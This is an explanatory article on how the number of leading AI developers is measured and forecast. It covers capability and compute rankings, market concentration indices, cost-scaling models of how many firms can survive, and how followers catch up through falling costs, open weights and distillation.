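# How AI developers' behaviour is forecast to change as the number of leading developers changes

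## What is a leading AI developer, and how many are there?

A small number of organisations develop the most capable AI systems, and nearly all of them are companies in the United States or China. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. Each decides for itself how soon to release a more capable system and how much effort to put into making it safe. Economists, game theorists and AI policy researchers try to predict how those decisions would change if the number of competitors changed. For example, they ask whether developers would move faster, spend more on safety or find it easier to agree to slow down if there were two or eight leading developers instead of five. They disagree about the answers, and most of all about whether competition among fewer leading developers is safer.

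Any such forecast starts from a count, and the count depends on definitions.

### Terms

The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A *leading developer* is a firm or state project whose best system is within a stated distance of the most capable one. There is no agreed distance, so a claim such as "there are five leading developers" means little without one. The *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If its followers are improving quickly, a developer can be well ahead on a test but have a lead of only a few weeks.

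*Safety investment* is the money, computing power, staff or time that a developer spends on making its systems less dangerous instead of making them more capable or releasing them sooner. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month of testing has invested a month in safety. A *race* is a situation in which each developer gains from arriving before its rivals and can speed up by taking more risk. Two firms that compete hard but can't save time by taking more risk are not in a race in this sense. A *development regime* is a lasting pattern in how fast the leading developers move, how much they spend on safety, and whether they cooperate.

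Much of the formal work predicts behaviour by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices from which no single developer gains by changing its own choice. Suppose that two firms, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The first to arrive earns 10 and the other earns nothing. At equal speeds each has an even chance, worth 5 on average. A fast firm beats a careful one for certain, but going fast costs 2 in expected accidents, and in this example the accidents hurt only the firm that causes them. The payoffs (A's first, then B's) are:

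| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A is fast** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both firms are careful, A can get 8 instead of 5 by switching to fast, so that pair of choices is unstable. If both are fast, each gets 3, and a firm that slowed down alone would get 0, so neither switches. Both firms going fast is therefore the Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer both being careful.

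If the cost of accidents rises from 2 to 6, a firm that speeds up alone gets 4, which is less than the 5 it gets when both firms are cautious, so caution becomes the equilibrium. The equilibrium changes at a cost of 5, half the prize. The same two firms, with the same strategies open to them, may therefore race or not depending on the cost of accidents, and much of the dispute about AI developers is about what the real numbers are.

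### Counting by capability

A straightforward way to count leading developers is to rank their best models on a common test. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 17 July 2026) reports that six developers had a model above 50 points. The table below shows how many of the six count as leading as the allowed gap from the top score widens.

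| Distance from the top score | Leading developers | Who they are (best score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59) |
| 3 points | 3 | also Moonshot AI (57) |
| 6 points | 4 | also SpaceXAI (54) |
| 9 points | 6 | also Z AI (51), Meta (51) |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Moonshot AI and Z AI are Chinese firms. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Surprisingly, Google does not appear at any distance in the table.

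In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had been above 50. The number of developers above that level tripled in six weeks, from two to six, although no company was founded or shut down. Such rapid change is a reason to doubt any forecast that treats "the number of leading developers" as a fixed input.

Later scores show a similar pattern with different developers. On the September edition of the index, Artificial Analysis had Anthropic and OpenAI level at 53 and Meta third among developers at 48. That made two leaders at a narrow distance and three within five points. At least six were within 13 points, including Z AI, Moonshot AI and the Chinese company Alibaba (with its Qwen model). Both leaders now have newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents one as the company's most capable, and in mid-November Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the index. Google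 also released new Gemini 4 models in the autumn, so the count at the wide distance may have grown again. A fair working figure for the second half of 2026 is two leading developers at the narrow distance and about six at the wide one.

A gap in points is only meaningful within a single edition of the Artificial Analysis tests. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model in July, scored 60 then and 50 on the September edition, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 59 to 47. Both scores fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because the models had got worse. The gap between the two also grew from one point to three, so a rule like "within two points of the top" would have counted both developers on the July edition but only Anthropic on the September one, with exactly the same models.

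The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a rival scale with a clearer unit. It fits one capability score to results from many benchmarks, giving more weight to those that best distinguish between models. Its zero point is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150), but equal gaps are meant to represent equal differences in capability anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A developer five points behind would then have a model that can complete tasks about half as long.

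Epoch also points out that both indices can be skewed because developers can tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. There is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively. Moonshot AI and Z AI, which lead the open-weight field, may therefore be further from the frontier than their scores suggest, in which case the wide count is too high. An index may also underrate a developer, because it covers only models that outsiders can test, and the developer may have a better one that it has not released.

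### Counting by compute and by country

A second approach is to count the developers with the most *compute*, the computing power they use to research, train and run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
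|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

By the median estimates, two developers are within ten per cent of the top, and four have at least half as much compute as OpenAI. The intervals are wide, mainly because Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their very large fleets of chips goes to their AI laboratories. Meta might therefore have less than half as much compute as OpenAI, and Google DeepMind might have the most.

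What I find useful here is harder to see from either ranking alone, so it is worth setting them side by side.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a developer as "frontier" if it has either very large resources or globally competitive models. Google DeepMind has nearly the same amount of compute as OpenAI, but had no model above 50 in the July ranking. Moonshot AI and Z AI both had such models, but Epoch does not rank either among the five developers with the most compute. Combining those five with the six firms from the July ranking gives a total of seven developers.

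Forecasters can use the capability count to see which developers are close enough to worry the leader today, but the compute count is a better guide to which ones could be close next year.

The leading developers come from two countries, at almost any cutoff for how far behind the frontier a developer can be. Four of the six developers in the July ranking are American and two are Chinese. How evenly the two countries share the field depends heavily on the measure. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026), reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many companies' models. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenRouter is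 one platform and attracts people who shop around for cheap models, so revenue is probably the better guide to who can pay for the next generation of systems.

### Measuring concentration

A simple count gives a large developer the same weight as a small one. Economists avoid this by using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding up the squares.

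HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, two equal firms give 5,000, and five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two firms split the market 80 to 20, the index is 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is about 1.5 for the 80–20 split. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

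Akimitsu applies the index to AI models in several ways. The compute row below is calculated from Epoch's medians, as if the five developers were the whole field.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier models" by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Compute of five American developers, end of 2025 | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
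| "Frontier models" by country, 2023 | about 2,977 | 3.4 |
| "Frontier models" by country, 2026 to July | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

The field looks fragmented when measured by developer (490) but looks like a duopoly when measured by nationality (5,539). Akimitsu's sample consists of model releases from Epoch AI's data, including 164 from 2025. Many of those 164 "frontier models" were far from the most capable, so the figure of 490 describes the organisations that release notable models and is a poor basis for estimating how many *leading* developers there are.

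The figure of 5,539 is based on only 23 models from part of a year, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A fairer comparison uses 2025 data for both figures. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations released 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040. The contrast remains, at roughly eight to one instead of eleven to one.

Even a perfect index of concentration would not be enough to determine how developers behave. Economists once inferred firms' conduct directly from market concentration, but have largely stopped. Akimitsu cites a warning from Berry and colleagues (2019) against reviving the practice, and an argument by Shapiro (2019) that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. The reason for a change in concentration therefore matters, and a statement that the number of leading AI developers fell from five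 to two is incomplete unless it explains how that happened.

### How the number changes

There are five main ways, and they do different things to the computing power and the people involved.

| Change | Effect on the count | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | One fewer | Returns to the market, where rivals or other industries can take it | Scatter, many of them to rivals |
| Merger | One fewer, if both firms were leaders | Pools under one owner | Pool, apart from those who leave |
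| Entry | One more | The newcomer must buy or rent it | The newcomer recruits, often from the leaders |
| Catch-up | One more | Stays where it was | Stay where they were |
| Government takeover | Depends on how many projects the state absorbs | Comes under state direction | Work for the state, or resign |

A developer can drop out of the leading group without going bankrupt, if it keeps releasing models but they fall behind the frontier. A merger does not always change the number of leading developers. When SpaceX acquired xAI, the number stayed the same because SpaceX, a rocket company, was not already a leading AI developer.

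Compute can move between developers without changing the number of developers, as happened after that merger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Together with part of a second site, the rental could cost $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 amounts to about half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025, and it now serves a direct competitor. xAI remained a developer and planned a large expansion of its second site.

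The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so entry looks more feasible than one might expect. The share left for others is shrinking, though. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch, the top two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80 per cent within five years.

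Formal models give different predictions depending on how the number of developers falls. For example, five developers with 100 units of compute each could become four in several ways. If one closes and the other four rent equal shares of its chips, each has 125 units and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is 2,500. If two merge instead, one developer has 200 units, three have 100 each, and the HHI is 2,800. If one closes and its chips go to an advertising business, the remaining four still have 100 units each, but the developers' total compute falls by a fifth.

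### Four reference points

Since the number can take many values, it helps to have a few fixed settings to compare.

In the **one-project** case, no other developer is within the stated distance of the leader. The leader could be a company or a *national project*, which is a single effort that a government runs or directs in place of competing firms. There may still be followers, and the leader's behaviour will depend partly on how far behind they are.

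**Two rivals** of equal size give an HHI of 5,000. The July ranking had two leaders if the cutoff is one point, both of them American companies under the same laws. An American project and a Chinese one would also count as two rivals, but their relationship would be very different.

A **small group** has between three and eight developers, each large enough that the others notice what it does. The wide capability count for 2026 and the five compute leaders both fit this range.

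In the **many** case, there are about twenty developers of similar size and the HHI is near 500. Akimitsu's developer figure fits this pattern, but only because the sample extends far below the frontier. No such pattern existed in 2026 among the systems closest to the frontier.

The boundaries are rough. Going from six developers to five probably changes the group's behaviour little, while going from two to one removes the only rival. A regime is also a lasting pattern, and companies that set budgets and sign chip contracts years ahead are unlikely to rewrite their safety policies because a ranking moved from two names to six between June and July. Before predicting a change of regime, a forecaster should ask whether the new number will still hold a year later.

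## Will rising costs leave fewer leading developers?

A developer stays in the leading group only while it can pay for the next model, and each generation costs far more than the last. Many observers therefore expect fewer leading developers. Whether that happens depends on how fast costs rise compared with developers' funding.

### The argument from scaling

AI models have generally become more capable as developers have trained them with more computing power. *Scaling laws* predict how much a model's performance improves with a given increase in compute. They reduce the risk of a very large investment, which encourages developers to make it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that leading laboratories increased the compute used for their frontier models about fourfold a year for fifteen years. Spending on that compute roughly tripled each year, growing more slowly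 than the compute itself because chips became cheaper.

At that pace, a developer with a flat budget would soon fall behind. The spending needed to stay at the frontier is a *fixed cost*, because it doesn't depend on how many customers the developer serves. Any firm that can't cover it from revenue or outside capital has to drop out of the leading group.

In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the blogger tmychow estimated what training a leading model might cost in 2028. OpenAI spent about $63 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If the cost rises 300-fold, a training run in 2028 will cost about $19 billion. That covers the chips only for the run's three months or so. A data centre lasts about four years, long enough for sixteen such runs, so building one would cost about $304 billion up front. An estimate based on the price of an xAI data centre is half that, $152 billion.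 Even the lower sum would, by tmychow's estimate, take all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, which spreads the cost over several years and leaves the cloud companies to raise the money. Even so, $304 billion spread over four years is $76 billion a year for a single data centre.

### How many firms a market can support

High costs need not mean few firms, because the market may be growing too. A textbook formula relates the number of firms to both costs and market size. Let S be customers' total yearly spending, F each firm's yearly fixed cost, and N the number of firms, all identical. The formula assumes that customers spend the same total whatever the price, so they buy twice as much if the price halves (*unit-elastic* demand). It also assumes that each firm decides how much to sell, knowing that extra supply lowers the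 price for everyone.

Suppose that one firm sells 1 per cent more. Total supply rises by 1/N per cent and the price falls by 1/N per cent, so the firm gains only a fraction 1 − 1/N of the price on each extra sale. It keeps expanding until that amount just covers the cost of serving another customer, which leaves it with a margin of 1/N on everything it sells. Its revenue is S/N, so before the fixed cost it earns

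S/N × 1/N = S/N²

New firms enter as long as S/N² is greater than F, and firms leave if it is smaller. The market therefore supports about

N = √(S/F)

firms. (The formula only makes sense for two or more. With this kind of demand, a single seller could raise its price without limit.) The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Smaller market | Larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Customer spending, S | $100 billion | $225 billion |
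| Fixed cost per firm, F | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| Number of firms, √(S/F) | 5 | 3 |
| Revenue per firm | $20 billion | $75 billion |
| Margin | 20% | 33% |
| Earnings before the fixed cost | $4 billion | $25 billion |

The larger market supports two fewer firms, even though customers spend more than twice as much, because the fixed cost has grown more than sixfold. The remaining firms need both more customers and higher margins to cover that cost.

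The number of firms depends only on the square root of the ratio of S to F, so it changes proportionally less than the ratio does. F has to rise by 56 per cent relative to S to reduce the number of firms from five to four, and more than sixfold to reduce it from five to two. If customer spending and fixed costs both triple every year, the number of firms doesn't change.

The result also depends on how hard the firms compete. If identical firms undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving a customer, no firm earns anything towards its fixed cost, and the market has room for only one firm. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of November 2024 was close to this, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. Customers also switched easily. tmychow found that the median model on the routing service OpenRouter stayed among the five most popular for only three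 weeks.

A shortage of chips weakens price competition, because a developer that can't serve any more customers gains nothing by cutting its price. Epoch AI reports that supply was tight in 2026 and that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent. The formula therefore probably describes 2026 better than 2024, but it would become less accurate if chips became plentiful.

The number of firms also depends on whether a firm can recover its fixed costs when it leaves. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* finds, in a similar model, that if firms can recover these costs, the market can settle at many different numbers of firms. As more of the cost becomes unrecoverable, the lower numbers stop being possible, because a newcomer that has already spent the money is a more credible rival. AI developers can recover some of their costs by renting their chips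 to someone else, as xAI did with Colossus 1, but they can't recover the cost of a finished training run. It is therefore safer to treat √(S/F) as an upper limit than as a prediction.

### When firms choose their own fixed cost

So far F has been fixed, but AI developers choose how much to spend, and they spend more when they expect a larger market. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) distinguishes two kinds of *sunk cost*, which is a cost that a firm can't recover. Technology fixes *exogenous* costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose *endogenous* costs, such as research or advertising, to make their product more attractive. A growing market makes room for more firms when sunk costs are exogenous, but when they are endogenous it raises the reward for having the best product, so firms try to outspend each other, F rises along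 with S, and the number of firms stays small.

A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose that customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, and that a 1 per cent improvement in quality raises the fixed cost by γ per cent. For a firm that starts level with its rivals, a small improvement in quality increases earnings in proportion to 2S(N − 1)²/N³ and costs in proportion to γF. At the firm's best choice these are equal. Free entry means that F = S/N², and substituting this gives

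(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

Customer spending has dropped out of the equation, so the number of firms depends only on γ.

| γ (rise in fixed cost for 1% more quality) | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
| 2.7% | 3 |
| 4.5% | 4 |
| 6.4% | 5 |

If γ is 2.7, a $90 billion market supports three firms that each spend $10 billion. A $900 billion market also supports three firms, each spending $100 billion. If the fixed cost stayed at $10 billion, the larger market would support nine.

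More firms can survive when quality is expensive to improve, because outspending a rival is no longer profitable. The argument about AI therefore depends heavily on γ. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, which suggests a high γ and a fairly large group of developers. But γ also depends on how much customers value each step. tmychow expects that if scaling continues to work, small gains in intelligence will bring very large economic returns, which would mean a low γ and only a few survivors. If progress slows, tmychow expects laboratories to find separate niches and more of them to last. γ is hard to measure for AI models because the value of extra capability changes with each new thing the models can do.

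Chip manufacturing shows how far the number of leading companies can fall as costs rise. According to tmychow, 26 manufacturers could make the advanced chips of the early 2000s, but only three could make those of 2020. Demand for chips and the cost of a leading-edge factory both grew enormously over those years.

Korinek and Vipra apply similar reasoning to *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. Training one has a high fixed cost, while adapting it to a particular use and running it cost much less. The same model can check computer code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many markets. As the required investment grows, a market of a given size supports fewer developers, and Korinek and Vipra describe a "growing force towards natural monopoly". A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can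 serve more cheaply than several.

Korinek and Vipra don't predict a monopoly, however. They expect the market to grow as well, and consider it unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster. They suggest that the rising cost of competing was an important reason why, in 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other young AI companies. But they also note that xAI reached third place on a popular ranking of models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still join the leading developers.

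### Could user data produce a monopoly?

Another argument for natural monopoly is that developers learn from their customers. A better model attracts more users, whose conversations and corrections provide training data that improves the next model. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this loop mathematically in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their analysis, the loop's strength depends on how efficiently a developer turns use into training data, divided by how quickly the data goes out of date.

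Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with four developers, one of which started with 10 per cent more data than the others. When the loop's strength was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the four ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the advantage grew until one developer had the whole market, no matter how much its rivals spent on research. They conclude that monopoly can follow from the technology itself, without any unfair conduct, and that breaking up the winner might not help because the market would concentrate again.

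The monopoly result describes what happens when the loop's strength is above a threshold, and Zhang and Zhang don't measure whether AI developers are above or below it. They set the strength to 1.2 in their standard case specifically to keep it below the threshold. They also ran 500 simulations with randomly varied assumptions, but varied each assumption by at most 20 per cent. The loop's strength could therefore not exceed 1.44, so these simulations don't test the monopoly result.

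Zhang and Zhang expect the industry to cross the threshold as user feedback and *synthetic data* (training data that AI models generate) become more important. User feedback is a reasonable basis for this forecast, but synthetic data is a weaker one, because a developer with enough compute can produce it without many customers. Korinek and Vipra also point out that user data isn't the main reason models improve. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough.

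Korinek and Vipra take another feedback loop more seriously. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best model may also make the fastest progress on the next one. If improvements don't become harder to find too quickly, its lead could keep growing until no rival could catch up, however much it spent. A single developer might then remain even if the formula allowed for five.

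### Costs and revenue in 2026

The figures for 2026 show both sides of the formula growing very quickly. Epoch AI collected the numbers in the table in May, several of them from press reports.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion (2025) | $50 billion (plan for 2026) |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | $3 billion (first quarter of 2026) | $6 billion (expected for the second quarter) |
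| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $9 billion (start of 2026) | $30 billion (end of March) |

By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion. It had grown faster than the company's compute bill, which one would not expect from the simple scaling argument. Epoch AI considers the first-quarter growth rate almost certainly unsustainable. One company's revenue can also rise because it takes customers from others, which does not change S.

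Companies' capital spending on chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies were increasing their spending by about 70 per cent a year. Much of this money pays for serving customers or for work unrelated to frontier models, so the total is a poor estimate of F. OpenAI's compute budget has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it covers running ChatGPT as well as research and training.

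A rough test is to assume that half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion is the fixed cost of staying at the frontier, which makes F $25 billion. Under the formula, customers would then have to spend $100 billion to support two developers, $225 billion to support three and $625 billion to support five. Two companies with Anthropic's May revenue would have brought in $90 billion between them, not quite enough to support two. If the fixed cost were $10 billion, the same $90 billion would support three.

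Neither answer is close to six, the number of developers in the wide count of July 2026. Either some of those developers have much lower costs than OpenAI, for instance because they build on open models or train more cheaply, or someone other than today's customers is paying.

### Who pays when customers don't?

The illustrative market with S at $225 billion and F at $25 billion supports three firms. If five try to stay, each earns $9 billion a year, which is $16 billion less than it needs to cover F.

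Investors can cover a gap like this for some time, and many of them back several rivals at once. tmychow notes that the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and four other AI laboratories. tmychow thinks it more likely that investors don't know who will win than that they expect several winners. A fund can do well if one of its seven investments succeeds and the rest fail. Outside capital changes neither S nor F in the formula. It postpones exits while investors hope that S will grow to $625 billion, the level at which five firms break even if F stays the same. If costs grow as fast as the market, the five firms never break even. For example, if S and F both triple, each firm's annual loss also triples, to $48 billion.

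Leading developers may also try to stop investors from funding several competing developers. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals.

Subsidies from large technology companies can last longer, because AI may be worth more to them than their AI customers pay. Meta earns its money from advertising, and it can benefit from a better model without selling access to it. Suppose that each developer's parent company gains B a year in this way. A developer then stays if S/N² + B is at least F, and the formula becomes

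N = √(S/(F − B))

If B is $16 billion, the same market supports five firms instead of three. Unlike investors' money, this benefit keeps the number of firms higher for as long as it is real. This is the strongest objection to the scaling argument, and it is consistent with Google and Meta being among the five developers with the most compute.

The parents can pay only so much. Epoch AI finds that capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. They can also get some of the same benefit by backing someone else's laboratory, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A few boardroom decisions could therefore reduce the number of leaders. If one parent concludes that B is smaller than it had thought, a leading developer can disappear while its market is still growing.

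Governments may fund developers for strategic reasons, without expecting a profit. If two states each insist on having their own leading developer, there will be at least two, however small S is. So far the largest government programmes support the chip industry. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and $47.5 billion for China's latest state-backed fund. Cheaper or more plentiful chips reduce F for every developer that can buy them, which helps a country's small laboratories as well as its leading developer. The sums are also modest by the standards of the scaling argument. China's whole fund would pay for between a sixth and a third of the data centre that tmychow projects for 2028.

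The last objection is that newcomers can still find chips, because most of the world's AI compute is outside frontier development. But spare chips don't directly change S or F, and they only help a developer that already has the money to buy or rent them. As the leaders take up the spare compute, others will have to outbid them, and F will rise. N falls less than proportionally as F rises, so a 30 per cent increase in the whole fixed cost reduces N by about 12 per cent.

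The growth in costs can't continue indefinitely either. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers have used up the spare compute, they could keep quadrupling their own compute each year only if the world more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, the leaders' costs will grow more slowly. If customer spending continues to rise, the pressure to consolidate will then ease, and a developer that has survived until that point may be able to remain a leader.

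### Extrapolating from the number of models

A forecaster can extend past trends in how many large models developers train, rather than reason from costs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this for *notable* models, meaning those with record performance, wide use, many citations, a very high training cost or historical importance. Epoch measures training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model.

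Epoch first estimates the computing power used in the largest training run of each future year by multiplying the money invested in the run's chips by the computing power a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts how many exceed a threshold.

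xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in early 2025. The median projection is that about 30 models will have passed this threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection is 61 models in the less expansive scenario and 528 in the more expansive one.

These numbers don't rule out consolidation, because they count models and one developer can train many. The threshold is also fixed, while the largest training runs keep growing. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about 2,000-fold in five years. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP was at the frontier in 2025 and will be ordinary by 2030. Hundreds of organisations could therefore pass the threshold even if only two remained near the frontier.

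A more relevant figure is one of Epoch's inputs, the number of models trained each year with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster | Models near the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, Epoch AI assumes that only one or two developers keep investing at this level, which works out to 1.5 to 3 models each. At the same ratio, the 11 models in the median scenario would come from roughly four to seven developers, about as many as in the wide count for 2026, and the 56 models in the aggressive scenario would come from about 20 or more. This conversion is crude, and Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work. It also describes the historical trend in near-frontier models as weak.

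Epoch's aggressive scenario has both the most expensive cluster and the most models near the frontier, whereas the scaling argument would suggest that higher costs leave fewer. The scenario assumes that investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue and therefore fund both larger clusters and more competitors. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress keeps costs down but drives most competitors away. Forecasters who treat rising costs as a sign of consolidation, without asking why developers are willing to pay them, can therefore predict fewer leading developers when there will be more.

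## Can followers catch up with the leaders?

Matching a capability that another developer has already reached costs less than reaching it first, and the cost falls every year, so a developer that can't afford to build the next frontier model may still be able to match the last one. The number of leading developers can therefore hold steady or grow even as the frontier becomes more expensive. Whether it does depends on how far behind the followers are and whether that gap is shrinking.

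### What it costs to follow

Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on training a model, and that the cost of reaching the same capability then falls by a factor of three each year. After t months, a follower pays

$1 billion ÷ 3^(t/12)

| Months after the leader | Cost of matching the leader's model |
|---|---|
| 6 | $577 million |
| 12 | $333 million |
| 24 | $111 million |

A follower with $333 million has to wait a year to match the leader's model, so the leader is at least 12 months ahead. A follower with $111 million has to wait two years. The threefold yearly fall in cost is only an illustration, and estimates of the real rate depend on which models they start from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. Later developers could match such models with far less compute, so an estimate that starts from them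 will show a very steep fall in cost.

The leader doesn't stand still in the meantime. Suppose that its spending triples every year, as spending on frontier training did for much of the past. Last year's model then cost only a third as much as this year's to begin with, and copying it today costs a third of that. A follower can stay one year behind with a ninth of the leader's current budget. More generally, if the follower's budget is a fraction b of the leader's, the leader's spending grows by a factor g each year, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor r, then

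lag in years = log(1/b) ÷ log(g × r)

| Follower's budget | Lag if the leader's spending is flat | Lag if the leader's spending triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the leader's | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| One third | 12 months | 6 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 12.6 months |

The lag is shorter when frontier costs rise quickly, but only if the follower's budget rises just as quickly. In the right-hand case, a follower with a flat budget falls another six months behind every year. Falling costs delay the exit of a developer that has stopped raising money, but they don't prevent it.

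### How followers catch up

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Both make old capabilities cheaper for everyone, including the leader, so they do little to help developers with small budgets catch up with those with large ones. Access to chips is also uneven. Akimitsu reports that one firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and that three firms make essentially all of their high-bandwidth memory. Because there are so few suppliers, export controls can keep the best chips from all of a country's developers.

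A follower with much less compute therefore needs some advantage that the leader lacks. Epoch AI looked for one that could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z AI put together.

A follower could overtake the leader only by inventing better methods. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has produced several methods that save compute, and a shortage of chips may encourage researchers to try riskier ideas. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI thinks richer developers are more likely to innovate faster.

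Copying an advance is easier than making it first, partly because followers already know it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first *reasoning model* (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Several other developers produced their own reasoning models within months of its release, some with several times less compute.

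Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and others have joined smaller firms such as Mistral AI in France. But researchers also move to the leaders, which can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China.

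A follower that knew exactly what to copy would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if copying were easy.

When a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), followers can start from the finished model instead of training one from scratch. How much this helps them depends on what developers choose to publish, and developers often change their minds. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with open ones.

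*Distillation* lets followers learn from closed models too. The follower sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion *tokens* (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

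Distillation transfers some skills better than others. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model of nearly the same size, counting only the parameters R1 uses for each token, scored 94.3 and 62.1. One about 25 times smaller than R1 by the same count scored 83.9 on MATH but only 33.8 on GPQA Diamond. To get strong reasoning on a wide range of tasks, followers also need to train a model through its own trial and error, not just on another model's answers.

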